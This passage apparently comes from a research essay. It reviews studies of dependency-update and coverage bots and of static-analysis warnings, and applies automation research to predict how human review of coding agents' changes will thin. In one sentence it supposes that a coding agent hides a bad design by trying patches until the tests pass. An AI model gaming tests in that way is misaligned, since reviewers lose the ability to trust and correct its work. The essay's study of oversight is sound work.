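| Regular | 502,752 | 70.1% | 4 hours | 1.8 days |
| Security, in projects that had set the bot up for regular updates | 13,406 | 73.7% | 4 hours | 3.5 days |
| Security, in projects that had not (or had stopped) | 23,907 | 76.0% | 18 hours | 8.2 days |

Dependabot's merge rate of 70% is more than twice Greenkeeper's, but the difference is not good evidence of growing trust because the two studies selected projects differently. Mirhosseini and Parnin included projects that had received as few as one pull request from Greenkeeper, while He and colleagues kept only projects that had merged at least ten from Dependabot, which raises the merge rate in their sample.

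Developers merged security updates slightly more often than regular ones, but took longer on average. In projects that had set the bot up for regular updates, the median was four hours for both kinds, but a minority of security updates waited a long time. Some developers said they didn't care about security holes in tools that never reach their users, which may explain some of the delay. In the survey, 73% said they prioritize security updates, but 56% disagreed that these take more work to review, which suggests that security concerns affected developers' urgency more than the care they took in reviewing.

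The bot probably kept projects more current. In 613 JavaScript projects studied by He and colleagues, dependencies were on average 49 days behind their latest release on the day of adoption and 25 days behind three months later. Their regression discontinuity model estimated a sudden drop of 31 days at adoption. However, the study had no comparison group, and the average had already fallen from 74 days to 49 in the three months before adoption, so some teams were evidently updating dependencies without the bot.

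Dependabot also tried to address suspicion with a compatibility score, the percentage of CI runs that passed when other projects made the same version change, for example from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5. The score is a sensible idea because it lets a maintainer use other projects' test results. But only 3.4% of the pull requests had one, because too few projects test any particular version change. Out of about 167,000 pairs of versions, fewer than 1,000 had more than 50 test results.

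Developers merged 30% of the pull requests when the score was below 80%, compared with 80% when it was perfect. They may have heeded the score, but it's also likely that an update that broke other people's tests broke theirs too, and that they would have rejected it without the score.

During the study period, 206 of the projects (11.3%) dropped Dependabot, but 141 of those moved to another automated system, usually the rival bot Renovate. The other 65, under 4% of the sample, may have gone back to updating by hand. Only 27 of the 206 gave reasons for dropping Dependabot. Nine complained of too many notices, seven that the bot could not group related updates, and seven of trouble with their package manager, the program that downloads and installs libraries.

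### Merging on green, or treating the bot as a reminder

The survey and the comments that came with it reveal two ways of using Dependabot.

Many developers merge any update that passes their tests. In the survey, 85% agreed that they respond fast to a pull request "if it can be safely merged". The statement doesn't define "safely", but He et al. take it to mean that the tests pass, and some of the written answers support this reading. One developer wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests."

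With this habit, nobody at the project reads the library's new code. Release notes probably get little attention too, and Dependabot couldn't supply any for a quarter of its pull requests. Some developers know they are skipping these checks. One who described merging about 60 updates a day added, "I don't know if some of the versions are not published by hackers".

Other developers use the bot only as a reminder. They let its pull requests pile up, then update everything together with the package manager and see whether anything breaks. This has some value, because a person chooses when to update and may try the program out afterwards. But the individual pull requests go unread, along with any release notes in them, and the bot eventually closes them. He and colleagues looked at ten closed pull requests on which someone had been active, and Dependabot had closed nine of them because of a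 newer release or a manual update. The library's code also goes unread, because a package manager downloads the new version without showing what changed.

Maintainers are unlikely to review a library thoroughly as a routine before merging an update, because of the time it takes. A merge after four hours leaves room for such a review, and some maintainers surely do one when an update touches something delicate. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) reviewed 22 of Dependabot's pull requests as a conscientious maintainer would. They downloaded both versions of the library, compared the code, and worked out whether the changes could affect the project. Each pull request took them between one and four hours.

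The median project in the Dependabot study received 204 pull requests in less than two years. At one to four hours each, reading them properly would take 204 to 816 hours, or roughly five to twenty working weeks. Maintainers would be faster than two outsiders because they know their own projects, and many updates concern minor development tools. Even so, hardly any volunteer project could spare the time.

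Most developers had probably never read the code of outside libraries, as the survey by Gousios and colleagues suggested, so it would be unfair to say that bots made them stop. Before the bots, a project took in new outside code only when somebody decided to update, perhaps twice a year. The bots brought in new code much more often, and developers did not increase their reading to match.

### Can tests stand in for a reader?

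If developers merge dependency updates whenever the tests pass, they rely on the tests to catch problems. Hejderup and Gousios measured how well tests do this in 521 Java projects, all with some badge suggesting that their developers took testing seriously.

Hejderup and Gousios listed every place where a project's own code calls an outside library, then recorded which of those calls ran during the project's tests. A photo-gallery program's tests, for example, might export an album and so call a library's page-making function, but never call the one that embeds unusual fonts. In the median project, the tests exercised 58% of the direct calls. For calls that reached the other libraries those libraries rely on, the figure was 21%.

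A test can run a piece of code without detecting a fault in it. To measure how often tests catch faults in outside code, researchers planted small ones in libraries, such as swapping a plus for a minus or "greater than" for "greater than or equal to", and produced 1.12 million faulty updates across 262 projects. On average, the tests caught 47% of the faults in libraries that a project used directly and 35% of those in libraries it used indirectly.

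Those percentages flatter the tests, because the researchers planted faults only in functions that the tests ran. A test suite can't catch a fault in a function that it never reaches. A rough correction, which Hejderup and Gousios do not make, is:

share of faults caught = share of calls the tests exercise × share of faults caught where they do

With the average values, this gives 0.55 × 0.47, or about 26%, for direct dependencies and 0.26 × 0.35, or about 9%, for the deeper ones. These are rough estimates, because the two measurements come from overlapping but different sets of projects and real faults aren't evenly distributed. Obvious faults, such as a function that no longer exists, are also much easier to catch than subtle ones, such as a swapped sign.

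Hejderup and Gousios judged the updates in four of the 22 real pull requests unsafe, and three of those four passed the projects' tests. This is consistent with the other evidence, though the sample is small.

Unsafe updates aren't rare, either. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) describes an experiment that brought the outdated dependencies of 18,415 Java packages up to date. Of those updates, 11.58% contained changes that broke the package using them. Some of the updates probably spanned years of releases, so a bot's smaller updates should cause fewer problems, but developers still have reason to be suspicious of them.

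Merging updates whenever the tests pass feels safe because most updates are harmless to begin with. Suppose a project gets 200 updates in a year, and four of them contain a hidden fault. Tests that catch a quarter of such faults will stop one. The maintainer merges the other 199, and 196 of them (98.5%) cause no trouble. If the tests caught nothing, 196 out of 200 (98%) would cause no trouble. The maintainer would barely notice the difference, so a long run of successful merges is very little evidence that the tests work.

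Researchers have tried to give maintainers a better check than their own tests. Hejderup and Gousios built a tool that traces whether a project can reach any of a library's changed code. It flagged 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies, while the tests caught 47%. But on the real pull requests, it also flagged six safe updates that the tests had correctly passed, and false alarms like these lead to notification fatigue. Another option is to pool the tests of several projects that use the same library. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) found that adding four other projects' tests nearly doubled the amount of the library's code that was exercised. The compatibility score also relies on other projects' tests, but those run only when the projects happen to update, whereas here they were run deliberately.

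### When the update is the attack

All of this concerns accidents rather than attacks. Tests check whether the PDF library still makes PDFs, so a version that does this correctly while also copying the user's passwords will pass. Better test coverage won't help much, because an attacker has good reason to leave the normal functions alone.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) describes an attack on axios, a popular JavaScript library, on 31 March 2026. Attackers got into an account on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download libraries, and used it to publish malicious versions of axios. These versions pulled in an extra dependency, which installed a program that lets an outsider control the computer. A maintainer who skimmed the new axios code might have found little there, because the harmful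 code was in the extra dependency.

Attackers don't always need to steal an account. Before the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, someone spent a long time winning the trust of the project's maintainer. In other cases, such as the JavaScript package node-ipc, the rightful maintainers shipped destructive updates as a protest. Tanaka and colleagues point out that in all these cases the harmful code arrives as an ordinary release and reaches the quickest adopters.

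Dependency bots lead projects to adopt new releases quickly. In the Dependabot study, 56% of the configurations had the bot check for updates daily. Being a day behind instead of seven weeks behind clearly helps when a release fixes a vulnerability, but it does clear harm when the release itself is malicious. Tanaka and colleagues don't estimate how many projects installed the malicious axios release through a bot, so the extent of that harm is unknown.

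A malicious update can do harm even if maintainers decline to merge it. CI has to install and run the new code to test it, so the code has usually run before anyone looks at the pull request. How much harm it can do depends on which passwords and keys the build can access.

Maintainers cannot assume that someone reviewed all the code in an update before its release. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) examined the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. They traced each changed line to the commit that introduced it and looked on GitHub for evidence that a second person had reviewed that commit. For 52.5% of the updates, reviewers had seen only part of the changes. Only 9.0% of the packages had full review for every update in the sample.

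GitHub's records miss reviews that happen elsewhere, so these figures may be somewhat too low. They also don't cover "phantom" files, which are in the published package but not in the project's public source code. Imtiaz and Williams found at least one phantom file in 20.1% of the updates. Most developers would look for a library's code on GitHub, where they would never see these files. Phantom files can have innocent explanations, such as being generated during packaging, but an attacker with a stolen registry account could also use them to add malicious code.

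Projects that use a library often assume that its developers have checked the code, but those developers may have merged it without anyone else reviewing it.

### Fewer, larger notices

Developers acted on the noise from dependency bots long before they acted on the danger. Most projects at first let Dependabot check often and open many pull requests, but later cut back. A study by He and colleagues found that 336 projects had lengthened the interval between checks. Nearly two thirds of the changes made to the limit on open pull requests more than 90 days after adoption lowered it. One developer allowed the bot only one open pull request at a time.

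Of the 84 developers who asked for a feature, 29 wanted grouped updates, the most common request. Some teams built this themselves. OddBird's *Replace Dependabot With a Single Dependency Upgrade Pull Request* (2022) explains how to replace a dozen pull requests a week with one scheduled pull request that updates everything.

Grouping updates makes sense for libraries that have to change together, and it reduces interruptions. It also makes each decision harder. If each of twelve updates has an independent 5% chance of breaking the build, the group has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²), and if it breaks, somebody has to find which update caused the failure. If the group passes, the maintainer has twelve new versions to consider at once, and each probably gets less thought than it would have alone. If the maintainer was already merging all twelve without looking, grouping saves eleven clicks without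 reducing scrutiny.

### Letting the rule do the merging

The same reasoning led some developers to automatic merging, in which a rule merges the bot's pull request once the tests pass. GitHub declined to build this into Dependabot because malicious updates could then spread without a maintainer supervising them. Developers used other tools instead, which merged 8% of the pull requests that He and colleagues studied. When GitHub later restricted what automated workflows could do with Dependabot's pull requests, several projects dropped the bot because their merging rules no longer worked.

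One survey respondent admitted that automatic merging "basically already happens when I merge such PRs". That developer's approval adds almost no scrutiny, so a rule that merges whenever the tests pass would be about as safe. A written rule at least makes the lack of review explicit, and the team has to state when it applies. A team that writes down "merge small updates of our formatting tools when the tests pass" has thought about which updates deserve a look, while a tired maintainer with sixty open pull requests may treat them all alike.

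Having a person click merge has some value in unusual cases. A maintainer who has just read that attackers have taken over axios will not merge an axios update, but an automerge rule will unless someone turns it off in time. A person might also notice something odd, such as a release from a library that had been dormant for years. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

He and colleagues favour offering automatic merging as an option for projects with thorough CI. They argue that npm and the other registries should check new releases for malicious code, since individual developers have neither the time nor the expertise. Several developers in the survey wanted this too. This may well be the right division of labour, but every project that merges automatically would then depend on the registries to vet releases well and quickly.

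### Waiting a week

A cooldown is a minimum age for new releases, meant to give the vetting time to work. With a seven-day cooldown, the bot ignores version 2.3.5 of the PDF library until it has been public for a week. Renovate introduced such an option in 2019 because authors could withdraw a package from npm within 72 hours of publishing it, which might break the build of a project that had already updated. Dependabot added its version in July 2025, mainly to protect against supply-chain attacks.

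Tanaka and colleagues examined how projects used Dependabot's cooldown feature up to the end of April 2026. They started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and narrowed these to the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (9.2%) adopted a cooldown. Adoption was still speeding up at the end of the period, though the researchers can't say how much of that was a reaction to axios. No project abandoned the feature permanently, but a few switched it off for a while because it stopped the bot from working.

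Most projects that adopted a cooldown kept it simple. A project can have separate settings for its JavaScript libraries, Python libraries and so on, and the 135 projects had 251 such settings with a cooldown. Of these, 244 had one general delay, and in 157 of those the delay was seven days. Fewer than 10% had different delays for large and small updates.

Of the 92 adoptions with an identifiable motive, 83 involved security. In 43 cases, the immediate trigger was a warning from an automated checker that scans configuration files for security weaknesses. So many maintainers may have turned on the cooldown to clear a warning, without considering how long their project should wait.

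Adopters also tended to receive more Dependabot pull requests, with a median of 54 over the ten months, compared with 19 for the other projects. They typically took 11 hours to merge one, compared with 19 hours elsewhere. Both times are longer than the four hours in the earlier Dependabot study, partly because that figure pools all pull requests and so gives more weight to the projects that get the most. Adopters wait for a release to age and then merge it fairly quickly, so the comparison doesn't suggest that they are inclined to deliberate over updates.

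On 14 July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's regular updates. Security updates still go out at once, and projects can change the delay or opt out. The 9% adoption rate is therefore out of date as a measure of how many projects wait.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly somebody catches the malicious release. Suppose npm removes the release either 12 hours or five days after publication. A project merges every update that passes its tests four hours after the bot opens the pull request, and the bot's checks for updates fall at a random time relative to the release. If the bot checks daily and npm removes the release after 12 hours, the project merges it if the bot's next check comes within eight hours of publication, which has a 33% chance (8 ÷ 24). The other entries are calculated the same way.

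| Bot's settings | Chance of merging if npm removes the release after 12 hours | Chance if npm removes it after five days |
|---|---|---|
| Daily checks, no cooldown | 33% | 100% |
| Weekly checks, no cooldown | 5% | 69% |
| Daily checks, three-day cooldown | 0% | 100% |
| Daily checks, seven-day cooldown | 0% | 0% |

Projects that moved to weekly checks because they were tired of notifications unintentionally gained fairly good protection against short-lived attacks. The three-day default cooldown fully protects against attacks shorter than three days but not against one that lasts five. Whether three days or seven is better therefore depends on how long malicious releases usually remain available. Tanaka and colleagues recommend studying this and stress that their results are not evidence that cooldowns prevent attacks.

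A cooldown also delays good releases, including security fixes. Dependabot's exemption for security updates solves most of this problem, but the bot can only recognise such an update if somebody has published an advisory about the hole. If a library's developers fix a hole quietly in an ordinary release, the fix waits with everything else, and attackers can compare the two versions to find what changed. Some adopters excluded their cryptographic libraries from the delay for this reason. For most projects, a week's delay seems acceptable. The average dependency in the Dependabot study was already 49 days behind when the bot arrived, and that delay wasn't designed to improve safety.

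The more troubling objection is that waiting works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime. If malicious releases are discovered mainly by developers who install them early and notice a problem, every project that adopts a cooldown removes a potential discoverer. With a default that covers everyone, discovery might come three days later. But if security firms and automated scanners find most malicious releases by examining new ones as they appear, detection doesn't depend on how many projects wait, and a universal cooldown has almost no downside. Tanaka and colleagues expect both detection tools and community reports to play a part, but give no figures on the split.

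Cooldowns also don't protect against an attack that nobody is looking for, such as a backdoor that a trusted maintainer of the library has carefully hidden. After the seven days, the bot opens the same pull request with the same version change, and the maintainer who receives it has learned only that nobody has complained yet about the library's code.

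## What did review bots change before language models?

Dependency bots write changes for people to judge. Before language models, review bots instead commented on changes that people had written, mostly by reporting a number. Wessel and colleagues studied 1,194 projects that had adopted one of four such bots. All but four of the projects used Coveralls (730) or Codecov (460). Both bots report test coverage but don't assess whether the code is correct, readable or wanted.

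The study therefore measures what happens when a coverage figure appears under every pull request. Its findings may not hold for bots that look for bugs or flag style problems.

### More merges, fewer rejections

Wessel and colleagues used regression discontinuity to compare the year before a bot's first comment with the year after, leaving out the 30 days around that comment. They measured most outcomes on a logarithmic scale, so an effect of 0.095 multiplies the outcome by e^0.095, or about 1.10. The table shows their estimates as percentages. Its last column adds the immediate jump to twelve months of the changed trend, with effects that could easily be due to chance counted as zero.

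| Monthly outcome | Jump at adoption | Change in monthly trend | Gap from the old trend after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | +10% | +0.4% | +15% |
| Pull requests closed without merging | −15% | −0.4% | −19% |
| Human comments per merged pull request | +2.3% | −0.2% | about 0 |
| Human comments per unmerged pull request | −2.5% | no clear change | −2.5% |
| Time to merge | +29% | no clear change | +29% |
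| Time to reject | no clear change | −2.8% | −29% |
| Commits per merged pull request | +15% | no clear change | +15% |

The percentages are approximate. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add 1 to every count before taking logarithms, and Wessel and colleagues don't say whether they did. If they did, the true percentages are larger for small counts. In a project that used to reject three pull requests a month, rejections would fall by 20% at adoption instead of 15%. The direction of each effect is the same either way.

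The model controls for the number of pull requests opened, so the extra merges don't just reflect more submissions. But the study has no comparison group, so if a new maintainer starts clearing the backlog in the month that a project installs Codecov, the bot's estimated effect includes the maintainer's merges.

The sample also favours teams that liked their bot. Wessel and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of a bot in use, so they removed 272 projects where the bot had posted nothing for four months. That made sense for their purpose, but it means the results describe teams that kept the bot and mostly leave out those that found it useless.

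### Did people talk less?

The study's abstract reports that review bots decrease "communication among developers". The trend in comments on merged pull requests did turn downward, but only slightly. Comments first rose by 2.3% and then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the old trend, so the fall took nearly a year to cancel the rise. Averaged over the twelve months, the model's estimate is about 1% more comments per merged pull request than under the old trend.

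If comments declined by 0.2% a month, a project with three comments on a typical merged pull request would take more than a decade to get down to two. By comparison, adopting CI was associated with a drop of about one review comment per pull request in the projects that Cassee and colleagues studied.

The raw number of comments probably rose by more than 2.3% initially, because the model for comments holds constant how long pull requests stayed open and how many commits they contained. Both increased at adoption, and both tend to go with more discussion.

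The paper's summary also treats jumps a little inconsistently. It reports no change in the time needed to accept a pull request because the trend didn't change, but merging took about 29% longer from the moment of adoption. That jump matters to readers who care about the first year.

An earlier version of the study, *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2020), by Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, found a somewhat larger decline. Comments rose by 1.8% and then fell by 0.3% a month, which cancels the rise after six months and leaves comments about 2% below the old trend after a year. That version included the 272 projects that had stopped using the bot, for a total of 1,466. If the bots were what reduced discussion, removing those projects should have made the decline clearer, but it became weaker. The two estimates are so close that this is only weak evidence,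 but it is another reason not to build a theory on the decline.

Individual projects differed too. Before the main study, the researchers looked at two projects that had adopted Codecov in 2016, the Julia programming language and the web framework CakePHP. Comments per pull request clearly rose in CakePHP but didn't clearly change in Julia, so the researchers expected comments to increase across the larger sample.

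Wilson (2021), in a review with the same title as the 2020 paper, fairly warns that the finding about communication "should be unpacked before it's shared", since the researchers couldn't see email or chat. Wilson argues that people comment less because bots get pull requests merged faster, but merging became slower.

### Confidence, or repairs?

To find out why these changes happened, Wessel and colleagues interviewed 12 open-source developers who had experience with review bots. Nine were both maintainers and contributors. The interviewer told the developers the main findings (more merges, less communication, and fewer and faster rejections) and asked them to guess the reasons.

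Their main explanation was that the bot's comment shows everyone the state of a contribution, so maintainers feel more confident merging it when they can see that coverage hasn't dropped. Developers also said that contributors change their code in response to the bot without talking to a maintainer, which leaves people free to discuss other things.

These answers are informed guesses about results the developers had just heard, and people can usually find a reason for a result they have been told is true. Four of the 12 developers were personal contacts of the researchers, and another five came through referrals. The interviews can suggest explanations for the effects, but they can't confirm that the effects happened.

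The two explanations have different implications for oversight. Suppose the contributor to the photo-gallery program submits her PDF export without tests. Codecov reports that coverage has dropped, and she adds three tests without the maintainer having to ask. The program is better tested, and nothing is lost. Now suppose she includes tests from the start and Codecov reports that coverage has risen. The maintainer merges the change without reading the code that builds the PDF, relying instead on a coverage figure that can't show whether that code is correct.

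The numbers fit better with contributors repairing their pull requests in response to the bot than with maintainers mainly skipping their reading. We would expect repairs to lead to more commits per merged pull request, a longer wait before merging and fewer rejections, and all three happened. Skipped reading should have made merging faster. However, both can happen in the same project, because extra time spent on tests could easily hide a few minutes saved on reading.

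Monthly medians can't settle this because they don't show the order of events within a pull request. A better analysis would check whether contributors whose pull requests lowered coverage added tests before any person commented. It would also check whether people commented less on aspects of the change unrelated to coverage, such as its design, when coverage rose.

Relying on test coverage is risky because tests can run code without catching its faults, as Hejderup and Gousios found with third-party libraries. If a test exports an album but never opens the file, the export code it runs counts as covered even if every page is blank.

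Maintainers' attention may have shifted more on the pull requests they rejected. After a year with the bot, they rejected pull requests in about 29% less time than the earlier trend predicted. The 2020 version of the study suggests that maintainers began concentrating on contributions more likely to be accepted. A poor coverage figure makes it easy to set a pull request aside, which saves time on hopeless contributions but can also mean losing a good idea whose author only needed some help with testing.

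### Did GitHub Actions lead to more rejections?

Two studies of GitHub Actions seem to contradict the finding that automation reduces rejections. Projects use GitHub Actions for much more than running tests, and many older review bots now have versions that run on it.

*How Do Software Developers Use GitHub Actions to Automate Their Workflows?* (Kinsman, Wessel and colleagues, 2021) compared the six months before 926 projects adopted GitHub Actions with the six months after. The number of merged pull requests didn't clearly change. Rejections didn't jump at adoption either, but they had been falling by about 0.4% a month and afterwards rose by about 0.4% a month, which put them about 5% above the old trend after six months. Kinsman and colleagues suggest that clearer feedback helped maintainers spot serious problems.

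Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis for 662 of GitHub's most popular projects, with a full year of data on each side of adoption. According to their published coefficients, rejections were rising by 1.2% a month before adoption, dropped by 4% when projects adopted GitHub Actions, and then rose by only 0.5% a month. After a year, rejections were about 12% below where the old trend would have put them. These figures don't support the paper's claim that rejections increased again and that this confirms the earlier result.

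The text describes a trend that changed from falling to rising, which matches the 2021 study but not this table. So only one study supports the claim that GitHub Actions increases rejections, and it found a small effect over six months.

The 2022 study also separates actions by type. Those that analyse code quality, including style and coverage, are the closest to review bots. In projects that adopted them, rejections had been rising by 1.6% a month but then fell by 1.0% a month, which leaves them roughly a quarter below the old trend after a year. Wessel and colleagues suspect that these actions help contributors fix pull requests that maintainers would otherwise have rejected. This agrees with the study of Coveralls and Codecov, and with the repair explanation.

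Neither study of GitHub Actions isolates the effect of starting to automate. Almost every project using GitHub Actions had an action that only fetches the code, and a typical project had four different actions. Many teams were also replacing an older service. Of the 209 discussions that Kinsman and colleagues sorted, 32 were about switching from another CI tool. For those teams, the studies compare two automated set-ups.

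The results on discussion are also inconsistent. In the 2022 study, comments on merged pull requests dropped by about 2% at adoption, then rose to about 5% above the old trend by the end of the year. That is the reverse of the pattern for coverage bots. Comments on rejected pull requests ended the year about 17% below the old trend. People whose work is rejected may be receiving less explanation, although the 2021 study found no clear change in comments on rejected pull requests.

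### Noise, newcomers and tests written for the bot

In an earlier survey that Wessel and colleagues summarise, 127 maintainers with experience of review bots reported that the bots had met their expectations by improving feedback, reducing the burden of maintenance, and helping to enforce coverage. They also reported three effects they hadn't expected: noise, more time spent on tests, and newcomers who dropped out.

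Noise is a problem because bots post in the same place as people. Codecov's comment can be longer than anything a reviewer writes. If three bots each comment on every version of a pull request, four versions collect 12 bot comments, with a maintainer's one question about the design somewhere among them. People learned to ignore Greenkeeper's alarms, but in a crowded review thread they may also miss what their colleagues wrote.

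Newcomers often struggle because they can't tell what they need to do in response to the bot. One developer complained publicly that a bot's comments needed more explanation, adding, "For a newcomer its not obvious at all."

Coverage figures can confuse people even when they are correct. Suppose the photo-gallery program has 10,000 lines and its tests run 8,000 of them, so coverage is 80%. If a newcomer adds 25 lines without a test, coverage falls to 79.8% (8,000 ÷ 10,025). If another newcomer instead deletes 100 lines of well-tested code that duplicate something elsewhere, coverage also falls to 79.8% (7,900 ÷ 9,900). The first newcomer should write a test, but the second has improved the program and needs to do nothing more. An experienced developer would tell the two cases apart from the list of files. A newcomer may conclude that the project doesn't want the change, or look for some unrelated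 code to test.

The evidence that bots drive newcomers away is thin. It comes from the impressions of maintainers, who rarely learn why a newcomer stopped replying. Many newcomers leave after one pull request anyway. A convincing study would compare how often first-time contributors return to projects with and without a bot, and none of the studies here did that.

The extra time on tests is harder to classify. Most teams that install a coverage bot want more tests, so more time spent writing them may mean that the bot is working. But interviewees also mentioned people writing tests to satisfy Coveralls, and the easiest way to raise the coverage figure is to write tests that run a lot of code and check very little of it. These tests take time to write and maintain, and they make the figure less informative for the next reviewer. The researchers didn't examine the added tests, so it's unclear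 how many were of this kind.

### Turning bots off, or putting one in charge

Quite a few projects seem to have dealt with an annoying bot by removing it. The bot had stopped commenting in 272 (19%) of the 1,466 projects that otherwise qualified for the study. The study had already excluded another 223 because the bot left no comments outside the first weeks. Wessel and colleagues checked some of those 223 by hand and found that certain projects had only been trying the bot out.

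Kinsman and colleagues found similar evidence in GitHub Actions. Projects removed the Coveralls action 62 times for every 100 times they added it, while the typical action was never removed. Some teams probably removed it only because they switched to a competing coverage service or rearranged their workflow files. Still, it seems that not every team keeps coverage reporting after trying it.

Teams that want to keep several bots can add what Wessel and colleagues call a "meta-bot", which collects the other bots' reports and moderates how they interact. In the example above, a meta-bot could make the human discussion readable again by replacing the 12 comments with one summary that it updates after each new version.

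However, a summary has the same weakness as a grouped dependency update. Somebody has to decide what goes in it, and people can easily overlook a warning that the meta-bot shortens to "coverage: minor drop". A summary also can't make a poor warning useful, so if most of the bots' comments don't matter, people will learn to skip the summary too.

### Warnings that have to earn their place

Large companies dealt with this problem by controlling which warnings reached developers. Besides reporting coverage, their tools used static analysis, which examines code for likely faults without running it.

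According to Google's book on software engineering, a static-analysis warning shown during code review counts as an "effective false positive" if the developer who sees it chooses not to act, even if the warning is technically correct. New checks have to keep their rate of effective false positives below 10%. Reviewers and authors can mark a warning as not useful, and the team that runs the system can switch off a check that collects too many of these marks.

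By this standard, Google would have switched off Greenkeeper's issues quickly, since probably more than half of them were false alarms. Coverage bots in open-source projects had no comparable rule. A maintainer could ignore Codecov's comments for years without anybody counting how often they led to a change.

Facebook's experience suggests that a low false-alarm rate isn't enough. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), by Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, reports that the company first ran its static-analysis tool, Infer, over the whole code base and gave developers lists of problems to fix. Developers fixed almost none of them. When the same analysis reported problems during code review, developers fixed more than 70%. The false-alarm rate was the same in both cases, but the warnings during review reached the person who had just written the code and still remembered how it worked.

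Google's rule can also exclude useful checks. Suppose a check for security holes raises 100 warnings, and 15 of them are real. At half an hour each, investigating them all takes 50 hours. If each real hole would take 40 hours to clean up after release, the check saves 600 hours of cleanup, but its 85% false-alarm rate is far above the 10% limit. The argument for switching it off is that developers who see 85 false alarms will stop reading the 15 real warnings, and will probably start to distrust the good checks displayed beside it. A company could instead send the warnings to a few security specialists, but most open-source projects don't have any.

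## What does this record predict for the oversight of coding agents?

Test results, compatibility scores and coverage figures let a maintainer accept a change quickly without reading it. If a photo-gallery program's tests pass, its maintainer can merge a new version of the PDF library in seconds, while reading what changed could take hours. These measures are usually right, so he keeps relying on them. He doesn't check for problems they miss, such as new code in the library that copies passwords, and because most updates are harmless, he may not discover this gap for years.

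Developers also get much better feedback on false alarms than on faults the tests miss. A false alarm wastes half an hour, and they know which test to blame. A missed fault may turn up weeks later as a bug report, and they will probably blame the code rather than the tests. Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on when it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed faults reduce reliance. But people can react only to the misses they notice, so developers will probably learn to distrust failing builds much sooner than passing ones, if they ever learn to distrust passing ones at all.

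### Older research on automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) writes about the people who run automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argues that designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", including watching the automation.

People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring controls that have worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A maintainer can likewise click "approve" on an agent's change without noticing what is in it.

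Even an attentive operator has difficulty judging whether an automatic controller is working properly, because it was installed to do the work better than he does. He can't follow each decision at the controller's speed, so he can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The controller may also hide a developing failure by correcting for the failure until it no longer can. A coding agent could similarly hide a bad design by trying one patch after another until the tests pass.

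Not all of this applies to code review, because Bainbridge's operator may have seconds or minutes to take over a failing plant, while a pull request can wait for days. She notes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure. Her paper is also a short review of other people's research, so it offers good explanations but little measurement.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly. Disuse is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Abuse happens when designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people can do the work that remains, and it can cause both misuse and disuse.

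The same maintainer can do both, by merging every update that passes its tests and ignoring every issue that Greenkeeper opens. It's harder to say when he is wrong to do so, because "too much" reliance implies a right amount, and the right amount of reading for an update to a formatting tool may be none. The predictions below are therefore about where people will scrutinize less, which isn't always a mistake.

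Coding agents also arrived in projects that had used CI for years. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns researchers against blaming language models for changes in review that CI had already caused. A fair test of most of these predictions needs to compare agent-written changes with human-written ones from the same projects and months.

### 1. Human review thins first on routine changes that pass their tests

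Dependabot is the main precedent for overseeing coding agents. Developers typically merged its pull requests within hours, and some said they almost never looked at them because they had tests. This is fairly strong evidence about version updates but weaker evidence about ordinary code, since the data that Rahman and Roy analysed give little sign that a passing build changed how much people commented.

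Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people let a computer assign most tasks when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. I would not expect the same pattern in code review, because a busy reviewer can accept an agent's change with one click but has to read it before overriding it.

Small changes attract fewer comments whoever writes them, so the prediction is that the gap in comments between routine and unusual changes will be wider for agents' code than for people's.

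### 2. Approvals without comment rise before review coverage falls

Many projects require someone other than the author to approve a change before it can be merged. A team has to change a setting to drop this requirement, and somebody may object, but reviewers can stop reading changes without taking any action. Teams will therefore probably keep recording approvals even after reviewers have stopped reading the changes.

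The evidence for this order of events is thin. After projects adopted CI, people wrote fewer comments while the projects kept merging changes, and at least one Dependabot user admitted to approving updates almost automatically. Comments also declined with the review bots that Wessel and colleagues studied, but too little to be useful evidence. None of these studies tracked approvals without comment from month to month.

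The prediction is wrong if review coverage drops while the share of approvals with comments holds steady. It applies only where approval is compulsory, because coverage can fall first in projects that let authors merge their own changes.

### 3. Human comments shift from assessing code to steering tools

This prediction has the weakest basis of the seven, because no study of CI or bots sorted comments in this way. It rests on how people dealt with the older tools. They restarted builds, changed the bots' schedules and capped open pull requests, but seldom discussed what was in an update.

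Reviewers may also have less reason to explain themselves to an agent. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* summarises research showing that code review spreads knowledge and awareness of the code among developers, besides catching bugs. A maintainer who writes a newcomer three paragraphs on why her export code will be hard to maintain may gain a better contributor. He has less to gain from explaining this to an agent, so he may just tell it to move the code to another file.

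That instruction could follow a careful assessment that he never wrote down, which makes the prediction hard to test. A rising share of steering comments isn't enough to confirm it, since people could be adding instructions on top of their usual criticism. The prediction fails if people write as many assessing comments per thousand changed lines on agents' code as on comparable human code.

### 4. Tests, workflow files and dependency lists get the least scrutiny for their importance

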